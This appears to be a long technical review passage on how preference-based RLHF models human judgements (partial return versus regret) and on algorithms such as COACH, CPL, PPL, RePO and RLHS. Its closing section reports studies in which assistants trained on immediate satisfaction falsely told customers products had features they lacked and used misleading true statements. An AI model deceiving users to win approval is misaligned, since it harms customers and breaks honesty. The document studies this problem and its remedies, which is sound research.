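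Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and is five steps from its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that evaluators will split evenly. The formal regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second, so the regret model predicts that evaluators will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

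In another of Knox and colleagues' illustrations, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In a second clip, a car that was about to crash swerves and only scrapes the wall. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −1. The first clip has a partial return of 0, because nothing bad has happened yet, and the second has −1, so the standard model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the car that is about to crash. The first driver started out safe and ended up facing a certain crash, which gives a regret of 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second driver could have done no better than a scrape, so the regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0.

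In both the clip of the doomed car and a shop conversation that ends at the checkout, the damage comes just after the part the evaluator sees. The regret model counts that damage but assumes the evaluator foresees it.

The two models agree if chance plays no part and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. They can disagree when segments start in different states or stop partway.

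### A gamble with two possible prizes

Chance makes formal regret harder to define. Knox and colleagues consider a task with a single decision. The safe action earns 0, and the risky action wins $r$ or loses 10 with equal probability. If $r = 11$, the risky action earns 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If $r = 9$, it earns −0.5 on average, so the agent should take the safe action.

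An evaluator who judges clips by partial return will prefer a win to the safe action, and the safe action to a loss, whichever of the two prizes is offered. If the evaluator never makes a mistake, the two prizes produce identical comparisons, and no algorithm can use them to determine whether the agent should gamble.

In principle, an algorithm could work out the prize from how often the evaluator makes mistakes. According to the standard formula, the evaluator would prefer the safe clip to the winning one about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. The algorithm would need enough data and an evaluator whose mistakes follow the formula exactly. Knox and colleagues call this reliance on noise "an undesirable crutch".

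Their general form of formal regret takes luck out of the calculation:

$$\mathrm{reg}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} [V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)] = -\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

The table applies all three measures to the gamble.

| Clip | Partial return, $r=11$ | Partial return, $r=9$ | Deterministic regret, $r=11$ | Deterministic regret, $r=9$ | General regret, $r=11$ | General regret, $r=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
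| Gambles and wins | 11 | 9 | −10.5 | −9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Plays safe | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gambles and loses | −10 | −10 | 10.5 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the general form, gambling is the better choice when the prize is 11 and the worse choice when it is 9, whether the agent won or lost. The deterministic form ranks the clips in the same order as partial return for both prizes. It also gives the winning agent a negative regret, as if it had done better than the best possible policy. People with outcome bias judge decisions similarly, and Knox and colleagues suggest using the deterministic form for evaluators who judge by outcomes.

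The general form describes an evaluator who rates a winning gamble and a losing one alike. The experiments on outcome bias suggest that few people do this. Suppose a designer fits the general form to someone who always ranks a winning gamble above the safe action and a losing one below it. If wins and losses appear equally often, the evaluator will prefer the gamble in half of the comparisons. The fitted model will then score the two actions equally, whether the prize is 11 or 9.

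Knox and colleagues built small grids containing gambles, ten for each of four pairs of payoffs, and generated 3,000 comparisons per grid from simulated evaluators. When the evaluators followed general formal regret exactly, learning with it led to near-optimal behaviour in every grid. When they followed partial return, learning with partial return failed in all ten grids where the prize was 1,000 and the loss 50.

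### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues also prove that the regret model, in its general form, is always identifiable, but the partial-return model is not. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons covering every pair of segments of a given length, with a simulated judge who chooses according to one of the models and some true reward. The model is identifiable if every combination of reward function and discount factor that best fits these choices has the same optimal policies as the true reward and discount factor.

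The proof for regret has three steps:

1. A best-fitting reward reproduces every choice probability, so it ranks all segments by regret in the same order as the true reward does.
2. Regret is never below zero, and it is zero only if every action in the segment is optimal. The segments at the top of the ranking are therefore exactly the optimal ones.
3. Together, these segments show every optimal action in every state, which is all that anyone needs to construct an optimal policy.

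The judge may make mistakes, as long as they prefer the segment with less regret more than half the time and are indifferent when the regrets are equal. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense.

Partial return can fail in three situations. One is when the judge makes no mistakes, as in the gamble. It can fail this way even when no chance is involved. Suppose a van can leave a car park through an exit that costs 10, or by a detour of two steps that cost 4 each. The detour is better because it costs 8 in total, but if each step cost 6, the exit would be better. A judge who compares single steps prefers a detour step to the exit in both cases, so the comparisons don't show which route the van should take.

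Partial return can also fail when the agent's actions affect how long a task lasts. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted choices between equally long clips. But adding 2 turns a penalty of 1 per step into a bonus of 1 per step, and an agent that should hurry to its goal then gets the most reward by never reaching it.

The remaining failure occurs when each segment is a single action, as is usual in training language models. With only one reward per segment, there are no later rewards to discount, so the comparisons contain no information about the discount factor. The discount factor often determines what an agent should do, such as whether to take a small reward now or wait for a larger one.

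The regret model outperformed the partial return model with both small and large datasets. Knox and colleagues simulated 100 random delivery grids, in which each model learned from choices it had generated itself. With 30 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour in 83 grids and the partial return model did so in 73. With 3,000 comparisons, the figures were 96 and 91.

The regret model also needs more computation. To calculate regret under a candidate reward, an algorithm needs the best policy for that reward, and the candidate changes at every step of training. Knox and colleagues prepared a set of policies in advance (70 for their main task) and used the best of these to approximate the optimal policy. This was practical in a small grid with six reward features. Algorithms that learn a policy without first learning a reward function avoid the problem.

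### What people preferred in the delivery game

To find out which model people follow, Knox and colleagues collected data from 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. A trip ended when the van reached its destination, which earned $50, or hit a sheep, which cost $50. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick, and squares could contain coins worth $1 or roadblocks that cost $1. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate the partial return and formal regret of every clip.

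The researchers excluded 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons.

The regret model predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for random guessing. Very roughly, the regret model gave people's actual answers a probability of 56%, and partial return gave them 54%. Neither model predicted individual answers well, though some of the error is unavoidable because no model can have a loss below 0.69 on a pair that a participant rated as equal.

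Knox and colleagues also fitted a model in which the parts of deterministic regret could have any weights. If partial return has a weight of 1, formal regret requires a weight of 1 for the value of the end state and −1 for the value of the start state. The fitted weights were 0.94 and −0.53. People therefore counted where the van ended up almost fully, but counted where it started only about half as much as they should have. Evaluators like these would give an agent too much credit for starting in a good position.

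The researchers then trained agents on the comparisons. With about 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the other model. With about 180 or more, both models always did, although the regret model's average score was usually slightly higher.

But the researchers had chosen some of the data to help partial return. Their first 1,437 comparisons included no pairs in which one clip ended the trip earlier than the other, so they could not determine the constant that partial return leaves open. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1, partial return scored −12.7 on these data and the regret model scored 0.999. When the researchers added pairs with early endings and set all rewards after the end of a trip to zero, partial return's score recovered.

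Most of this gap therefore comes from the missing constant. The difference between 0.57 and 0.62 is better evidence about how people judge. The game involved no chance, so the two forms of formal regret were identical and the study could not show whether people ignore luck.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Many systems trained on the partial-return assumption work well, which may seem surprising if people judge by regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. The standard method fits a function whose sum over each clip predicts people's choices. If those choices depend on regret, that function is the optimal advantage $A^*$. Designers then treat it as a reward and train an agent to maximise its total.

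This mistake is harmless if the advantage function is exact. In the earlier example of an agent five steps from its goal, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. In every state the best action scores 0 and all worse actions score less, so an agent can reach the maximum total of 0 only by acting optimally, whatever the discount factor. Learning can even be faster than with the true reward, because the agent is penalised for each wrong step immediately. Knox and colleagues confirmed this in 100 simulated grids, using a standard learning algorithm and an advantage function learned from 100,000 comparisons.

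Learned functions have errors, however, and the comparisons still don't determine what constant is added to every step's score. Suppose the function gives 1.5 to a step towards the goal and −0.5 to a step away. The difference is the correct 2, so the function fits comparisons of equally long clips perfectly. An agent that takes the action with the higher score walks to the goal. An agent that treats the scores as rewards gains 1 point every time it steps forward and back, so it can do this forever without reaching the goal. If the errors make the scores too low instead, every loop loses points, and the agent will try to end the task even when it should continue.

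Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the learned function in 1,080 simulated runs. Performance differed in only 75. In 73 of those, they had correctly predicted which agent would do better, based on whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total and whether the best policy would end the task. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of zero, reduced the errors but didn't remove them.

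The same idea suggests that the scores used to train chatbots can be read as advantages rather than rewards. Usually a reward model scores one response at a time, and training treats each response as if nothing came after it, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. This makes sense if the scores are advantages, which already include later consequences, but it is strange if they are rewards, because a response can please the user now and cause trouble three messages later.

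The code is the same under both interpretations, so we can't infer from the success of chatbots which is right. The difference matters when designers decide what to ask of evaluators. If the scores are advantages, all the foresight in the system has to come from the evaluators, and a misled buyer at the checkout can't provide it.

### Changing how people answer

A designer can also keep the formula fixed and try to get people to give answers that fit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this with the delivery game: showing participants the partial return or regret of each clip, teaching them to calculate one of these quantities, and changing only the wording of the question. The table gives the percentage of answers that the target model predicted correctly, assuming that people always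 choose the clip it rates higher.

| What the researchers did | Target model | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the numbers | partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showed the numbers | regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Taught the calculation | partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Taught the calculation | regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Taught the calculation, then tested people in a new game | partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
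| Taught the calculation, then tested people in a new game | regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people the numbers had a clear effect, but designers can only do this if they already know the reward, and then they don't need to learn it. Teaching people is more practical, and it worked for both models as long as people stayed in the same game. In the new game, with spaceships and different rewards, teaching regret made no difference. The participants who had learned regret found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned partial return, and they felt less able to do the calculation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect they were tired.

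Regret also had less room for improvement, because the control groups already answered more in line with it. People seemed to find it more sensible too. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants taught in the original game rated their agreement with the rule at 6.3 on average for regret and 4.2 for partial return. Teaching partial return can therefore produce consistent labels from people who only partly agree with the rule.

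Consistent labels also don't guarantee a good agent. People trained to judge clips by partial return gave answers that fitted that model much better, but agents trained on those answers often performed badly. The clips were mostly random and rarely included the early endings needed for learning from partial return. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with early endings made near-optimal behaviour more common.

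The groups were small, with about 40 people each where the researchers showed the numbers and 9 or 10 in the other experiments. The researchers also excluded many participants, including 33 of the 60 in the experiment on wording. The large effects of teaching are still fairly convincing, but the small differences between questions could easily be due to chance.

Another experiment introduced luck through tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. For the question "Which path do you prefer?", the deterministic form predicted 67.8% of answers and the general form 65.9%, too close to show whether people were judging outcomes or decisions. Asking which path reflected better decision-making should have favoured the general form, but its accuracy fell to 61.2%, although the change was not statistically significant. A question meant to favour the deterministic form, "Which path do you prefer to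 start with?", significantly improved the fit of the general form. Designers should therefore test whether people interpret a question as intended before relying on it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that designers could deliberately collect several kinds of answers. People can judge outcomes, such as winning a lottery being better than losing it, and also decisions, such as buying the ticket being a mistake. An agent could learn more from both kinds of judgement than from either alone.

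These methods are meant to change how people express what they want without changing what they want. The experiments could not really test whether the methods do this, because the researchers told participants at the start what to value.

### Can the judge recognise the best option?

The regret model assumes that evaluators can tell optimal behaviour from suboptimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less accurate when people have less expertise. They designed the delivery game so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was usually hard to find, and the regret model still predicted choices better than partial return did. However, they had taught participants all the rules, and they excluded 93 of the 143 participants. Although the result is good evidence about people who understand a task well, it is therefore weak evidence about the average user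 of a shopping assistant.

An algorithm that uses the regret model can draw the wrong conclusion about what people want if they don't know which options were available. Suppose an evaluator compares two purchases of the television without 8K, one in a shop that also stocked a suitable 8K set and one in a shop that didn't. The formal regrets are 2 and 1, as before, so the regret model predicts that the evaluator will prefer the purchase in the second shop 73% of the time. But an evaluator who doesn't know what either shop stocked will choose each purchase half the time. The algorithm will then infer that the regrets were equal, and therefore that the 8K set in the first shop was worth no more than buying nothing.

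Comparing two choices made in the same shop avoids this error. The value of the best option is the same for both choices and cancels out, so the evaluator only has to judge where each choice led. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used pairs with the same starting point in their experiments on teaching and wording. Evaluators still have to judge how good each end state is, which a buyer at the checkout often can't do.

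People also depart from the model for reasons other than lack of knowledge. Even when participants could see each clip's exact regret on the screen, about a quarter of their answers disagreed with it. Nobody had told them to use the number, so some may have ignored it, and others may have cared about something else.

The assumption fails badly when a judge follows partial return, which takes no account of where a clip leads. In Knox and colleagues' simulations, agents did worse when the regret model learned from such a judge than when the partial-return model learned from a judge who followed regret. The regret model may therefore be riskier when evaluators can't see beyond the end of the clip.

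## Training a policy directly on regret

Whether an action deserves praise depends on what the judge compares it with. Suppose that from an agent's current position in a game, a perfect player would score 10 on average, and the agent would score 4 if it played as usual. The agent then makes a move after which a perfect player would score 7 and the agent would score 5. A coach could sum up that move with any of four numbers.

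| What the coach measures | Formula | Number |
|---|---|---|
| How much a perfect player could still score | $Q^*$ | 7 |
| The gain over the agent's usual play | $Q^\pi - V^\pi$ | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| The loss against perfect play, if the agent plays perfectly from now on | $Q^* - V^*$ | 7 − 10 = −3 |
| The loss against perfect play, if the agent carries on as usual | $Q^\pi - V^*$ | 5 − 10 = −5 |

A coach comparing the move with the agent's usual play will praise it, while one comparing it with perfect play will criticise it. An algorithm that assumes the wrong comparison will misinterpret the coach's judgement. The regret model that Knox and colleagues proposed assumes that coaches compare moves with perfect play. Since 2023, researchers have developed algorithms that adjust the policy directly, which avoids the heavy computation of learning a reward first.

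### Praise that depends on the learner

TAMER learns to predict how a human trainer will rate each action, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) tested it on Tetris, where the agent cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) found that people without technical training could teach such agents two different tasks.

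TAMER relies on the rating of an action staying the same as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In the first two rounds, each participant saw either a bad dog that walked straight through the forbidden squares, an "alright" dog that took a safe detour, or a good dog that took the shortest safe route. In the third round every dog took the detour, and participants rated each step from −50 to 50.

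People who had watched the bad dog gave the first step of that round an average of 9.8, while those who had watched the alright dog gave it −18.3 and those who had watched the good dog gave it −10.8. People therefore praised or blamed the dog for the same step depending on what it had done before.

The ratings don't exactly match the advantage over the dog's usual behaviour. A dog that always takes the detour does no better or worse than usual by taking it, so its advantage is zero, yet it got the lowest average rating (though not significantly lower than the good dog's). Participants may also have been comparing the step with the best route.

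MacGlashan and colleagues nevertheless built their algorithm, COACH, on the advantage. When a trainer gives feedback $f$ on an action, COACH changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. In many reinforcement learning algorithms, a second network called a critic estimates the advantage and supplies $f$. COACH puts the trainer in the critic's place.

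This lets a trainer praise a mediocre action while it improves on the agent's usual play and criticise it once the agent plays better. In the game above, the move is worth 1 to an agent that usually scores 4, but it would be worth −3 if the agent learned to play perfectly.

One of the researchers used COACH to train a small wheeled robot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but not the two that combined several skills, and it tended to forget. In one test of TAMER, the trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. It then drove forward, because that one small reward had lowered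 the reward TAMER predicted for staying still. With COACH, any reward for staying still would have strengthened the behaviour. But the trainer knew both algorithms well, so this is weak evidence about what ordinary users could achieve.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback is an advantage. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges when trainers give advantages, rewards or comments on the policy.

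### From advantage to probability

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) returns to comparisons between clips, with perfect play as the standard. Its algorithm, CPL, uses the fact that in one version of reinforcement learning, the optimal advantage of an action equals a constant times the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives that action.

That version, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, gives the agent a bonus for varying its behaviour. Each action earns an extra $-\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is larger for less likely actions, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. In any state, the best policy chooses its probabilities to maximise

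$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,[\,Q^*(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)\,]$$

The result follows in three steps:

1. At the maximum, the bracket has the same value for every action. If it were higher for one action, shifting a little probability to that action would raise the total.
2. The total is an average of the brackets, so it equals that shared value. The total is also what the best policy achieves from this state, which is $V^*(s)$.
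3. Therefore $Q^*(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s) = V^*(s)$, which rearranges to $A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$.

For the two televisions that score 1 and −1, with $\alpha = 1$, the best policy in this sense buys the good set 88% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. The advantages are the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.127 and −2.127. They differ by 2, as the scores do. The good set's advantage is slightly below zero because $V^*$ now includes the bonus for variety, which makes it 1.127 rather than 1.

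CPL can therefore score a clip using only the policy it is training:

$$S = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

For a preferred clip with score $S^+$ and a rejected one with score $S^-$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-(S^+ - S^-)})$. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with log-probabilities in place of rewards.

Suppose each clip has two actions, with $\alpha = \gamma = 1$. The policy gives the actions in the preferred clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the rejected clip 0.5 and 0.8. The products are 0.2 for the preferred clip and 0.4 for the rejected one, so the predicted probability of the person's choice is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third, and the loss is 1.10. If training changes the products to 0.36 and 0.12, the predicted probability rises to three quarters and the loss falls to 0.29. Training changes the policy directly, so no reinforcement learning is needed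 afterwards.

The substitution also removes the undetermined constant that caused agents to walk in circles or end tasks too early, because adding a constant to every log-probability would mean the probabilities no longer sum to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy given unlimited comparisons from a judge who follows the regret model.

With limited data, the policy can also shift probability to actions that nobody judged without raising the loss. For example, halving both products, to 0.18 and 0.06, leaves the loss at 0.29. Hejna and colleagues discourage this by multiplying the rejected clip's score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, halving both products raises the loss from 0.67 to 0.86.

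### What the robot experiments tested

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. They trained policies to a success rate of about 50%, recorded 2,500 attempts and cut 64-step clips from them. Another program, which they had trained to succeed every time, labelled each comparison between clips according to its own estimate of the regret.

The main baseline, P-IQL, learns a reward function first and then a policy. When each clip appeared in only one comparison, CPL succeeded more often than P-IQL in five of the six tasks. When the agents worked from camera images, the two methods did about equally well on the same kind of data, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used less than a quarter of the parameters.

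These labels fit the regret model by construction, so the results are good evidence that CPL can learn from judgements of regret, but no evidence that people make them.

One experiment did use human labels, which other researchers had collected for simulated walking and hopping robots. The table gives benchmark scores, where higher is better. Preference Transformer, the method that came with the data, also learns a reward first.

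| Robot and data | Human comparisons | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert behaviour | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replayed training | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium and expert behaviour | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replayed training | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL won clearly once and lost badly once. According to Hejna and colleagues, one person made these comparisons using rules planned in advance, which may explain the loss. There were also too few comparisons to train CPL directly, so the researchers trained a model to predict the person's choices and used it to label many more pairs. Applying fixed rules to clips of a simulated robot is very different from looking back on a decision and regretting it.

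### Allowing for who was acting

CPL scores every action as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that this misinterprets clips from imperfect agents. If clips of the cliff road described earlier come from both perfect drivers and drivers who sometimes slip, and nobody records who was driving, the algorithm may attribute the difference in results to chance.

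Their algorithm, PPL, measures how far an action falls short of perfect play if the agent carries on as before, which is the −5 in the game. It needs the behaviour policy $\mu$, the one that produced the clip. The score splits into two parts:

$$Q^\mu - V^* = (Q^* - V^*) - (Q^* - Q^\mu)$$

In the game this is −5 = −3 − 2. The first part is $\alpha \log \pi^*$, as in CPL. Cho and colleagues prove that the second part is $\alpha \bar D(\mu \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where $\bar D$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the behaviour policy $\mu$ and the best policy $\pi^*$ over the states $\mu$ goes on to visit. This divergence measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ, and is the average of $\log(\mu/\pi^*)$ over the actions that $\mu$ takes.

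We can check this with the television example. Suppose an action leads to the shop, where a buyer picks one of the two sets at random. The buyer's average score is 0 and the bonus for variety is 0.693, for a total of 0.693, while the best policy achieves 1.127. The shortfall is 0.434, which equals the divergence between the buyer's probabilities (50%, 50%) and the best policy's (88%, 12%).

PPL keeps CPL's loss but changes the score of a clip to

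$$S = \alpha \sum_t \left[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \bar D_t(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right]$$

Training thus also moves the policy towards whichever policy produced the preferred clip and away from the one that produced the rejected clip. Calculating $\bar D$ exactly would require many new simulations, so Cho and colleagues estimate it from the next few actions in the clip. With a lookahead of zero steps, PPL becomes CPL.

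The experiments used the same six robot tasks, and a trained program again judged the clips, with no human labels. The table gives the average success rate over the tasks, in per cent. "Imitation" means copying the preferred clips. In dense data the judge compared every pair of clips, and in sparse data each clip appeared in one comparison.

| Data | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
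| New data, one level of skill, dense | 58 | 63 | 51 | 68 |
| New data, one level of skill, sparse | 55 | 69 | 51 | 72 |
| New data, two levels of skill, dense | 43 | 52 | 34 | 57 |
| New data, two levels of skill, sparse | 44 | 58 | 40 | 66 |
| Hejna and colleagues' data, dense | – | – | 64 | 65 |
| Hejna and colleagues' data, sparse | – | – | 62 | 63 |

PPL has a large lead over CPL on Cho and colleagues' new data, but almost none on the data Hejna and colleagues used for CPL. Both sets include clips from agents that succeeded about half the time, so imperfect behaviour can't be the whole explanation. Cho and colleagues also kept the part of each recording after the robot had succeeded, which Hejna and colleagues had cut, and their labels may have been noisier. CPL did worse than plain imitation on the new data, so it may work poorly on such recordings.

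Better evidence for the correction comes from an experiment in which Cho and colleagues ran PPL without the true behaviour policies, which the correction relies on. They instead assumed that each agent had been certain to take the actions it took. Performance fell only slightly when all the clips came from agents of one skill level, but much more when they came from agents of two skill levels, as expected if knowing which agent was acting helps.

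### Regret in language models

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, adapt PPL to chatbots. In their algorithm, RePO, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next piece of text. Repeating the three-step derivation with the usual RLHF penalty for differing from a reference policy, instead of the bonus for variety, gives $A^* = \alpha \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, a form that *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) also uses. The score of an answer becomes

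$$S = \alpha \sum_t \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \bar D_t(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right]$$

Without $\bar D$, this is DPO.

Kim and colleagues justify the extra term by arguing that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what else the writer could have done. They needed a new argument because writing a word always adds exactly that word to the text, so an algorithm can't mistake weak writing for bad luck. They support their claim with psychology research, but their own experiments don't test it.

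For one set of experiments, four language models answered 16,000 prompts, and another model, GPT-5-mini, scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and another chosen at random became the rejected one. The conference abstract of *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* describes the preference data as human-annotated, but the appendix describes only this automatic procedure. For mathematics, the researchers built more than 60,000 pairs by checking which solutions had the right answer, again without any person comparing the answers.

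The table shows results for two small models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard give the percentage of answers that a judge model preferred to a competitor's. GSM8K and MATH give the percentage of problems solved. KTO is a method based on how people weigh gains and losses, and it doesn't use regret.

| Test | Model size | DPO | KTO | RePO | RePO without $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
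| AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) | 1.7B | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 | 35.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.7B | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 | 26.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 4B | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| GSM8K | 1.7B | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| GSM8K | 4B | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| MATH | 1.7B | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| MATH | 4B | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 | 65.7 |

RePO beats DPO in all seven rows, but KTO beats RePO in four of them, so a method can improve on DPO without using regret. The mathematics comparison also gives RePO an advantage, because Kim and colleagues tuned only their own method there and trained it with a learning rate ten times higher than the others'. In another of the paper's experiments, the larger model scored 63.7 on MATH with DPO, which removes most of RePO's lead.

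The version of RePO that ignores the behaviour policy does about as well as the full one, which suggests that knowing which policy wrote an answer adds little here. RePO's gains may come partly from how Kim and colleagues estimate $\bar D$, which gives more weight to the end of an answer, where the solution to a mathematics problem usually is. The recorded probabilities under $\mu$ are fixed during training, so the policy can improve the extra term only by changing its own probabilities for the later parts of each answer. In an answer with five steps, the first step counts once in the total score and the fifth about three times.

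This could also explain a result that Kim and colleagues attribute to regret. They cut the endings off correct solutions and added pairs in which the complete version was preferred to the shortened one. With these pairs, the smaller model's GSM8K score rose from 72.6 to 77.7 under DPO but hardly changed under RePO. They conclude that RePO already has a human-like preference for finished reasoning. But a method that gives extra weight to endings would gain less from such pairs whether or not people judge by regret.

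The main data could not distinguish regret from reward. The regret and partial-return models predict the same choices here, because both answers in a pair started from the same prompt and ran to the end, and each choice of word always led to the same next state. A direct test would be to have people compare unfinished solutions, with some told that a strong model will finish them and others that a weak model will. If people judge as Kim and colleagues suppose, the two groups should sometimes prefer different solutions.

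## Asking for feedback after the outcome is known

An evaluator who compares unfinished work has to guess how it will turn out. In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback. Liang and colleagues designed it for AI systems that give advice, because the value of advice depends on what happens to the people who follow it.

### Why on-the-spot ratings reward raised expectations

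Liang and colleagues divide time into a conversation, which ends at step $k$, and the next $N$ steps, in which the person acts on the advice. What the person gets out of those steps is

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Let $z$ be the person's state of mind when the conversation ends. Let $EU(s,z)$ be the average of $U$ for someone in that state of mind when the world is really in state $s$. The foresight value and the expected hindsight value are then

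$$V_{\text{fore}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[EU(s,z)] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hind}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\,[EU(s,z)]$$

Here $b$ is what the person believes about the world, and $P^W$ is the prediction of a world model, a separate program that simulates outcomes. The person's beliefs affect what they do in both formulas. Only the foresight value also depends on how well they expect things to turn out, so an assistant can raise that value just by making people optimistic.

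In one of Liang and colleagues' test cases, a customer needs an 8K television and none of the shop's three sets has 8K. If the assistant admits this, the customer buys nothing and both values are 0. The assistant trained on immediate feedback instead told the customer that two of the sets had 8K. Suppose the customer is now 95% sure and buys one. The foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, while a world model that includes the set's real resolution gives −1. Training on the foresight value favours the lie because the truth would disappoint the customer. If the shop had stocked a cheap 8K set, an honest answer would have pleased the customer just as much.

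*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, measured how this training changes an assistant's claims. The researchers controlled what information the assistant had about the cheapest product. When that information showed that the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, false claims that it had the feature rose from 11.8% of cases before training on immediate satisfaction to 67.9% afterwards. When the assistant had no information about the feature, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers in a multiple-choice test. They concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, not more confused about them.

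The same training made paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, more harmful. Paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 in how well the customer's purchase turned out before training, and a drop of 0.89 afterwards. Checking each sentence for accuracy would miss this kind of deception, but the customer may notice it when the product arrives.

### From advice to update

RLHS produces a training label in five steps:

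1. **Advice.** A simulated customer with a fixed requirement talks to the assistants of two shops.
2. **Choice.** In each shop, the customer buys one of three products or nothing.
3. **Outcome.** The world model reports whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. **Judgement.** The customer, who now knows the outcomes, picks the shop that gave better service.
5. **Update.** PPO or DPO adjusts the assistant to make the preferred kind of conversation more likely.

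Ordinary training on immediate feedback skips the third step. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer and supplied all the judgements. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each of two smaller assistants, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and held back 1,000 of each set to check the training. People were involved only in testing the finished assistants.

The first version of the work, a 2024 workshop paper, emphasised the benefits of simply delaying human feedback. Simulation avoids the delay and provides the data without anyone having to buy a bad television.

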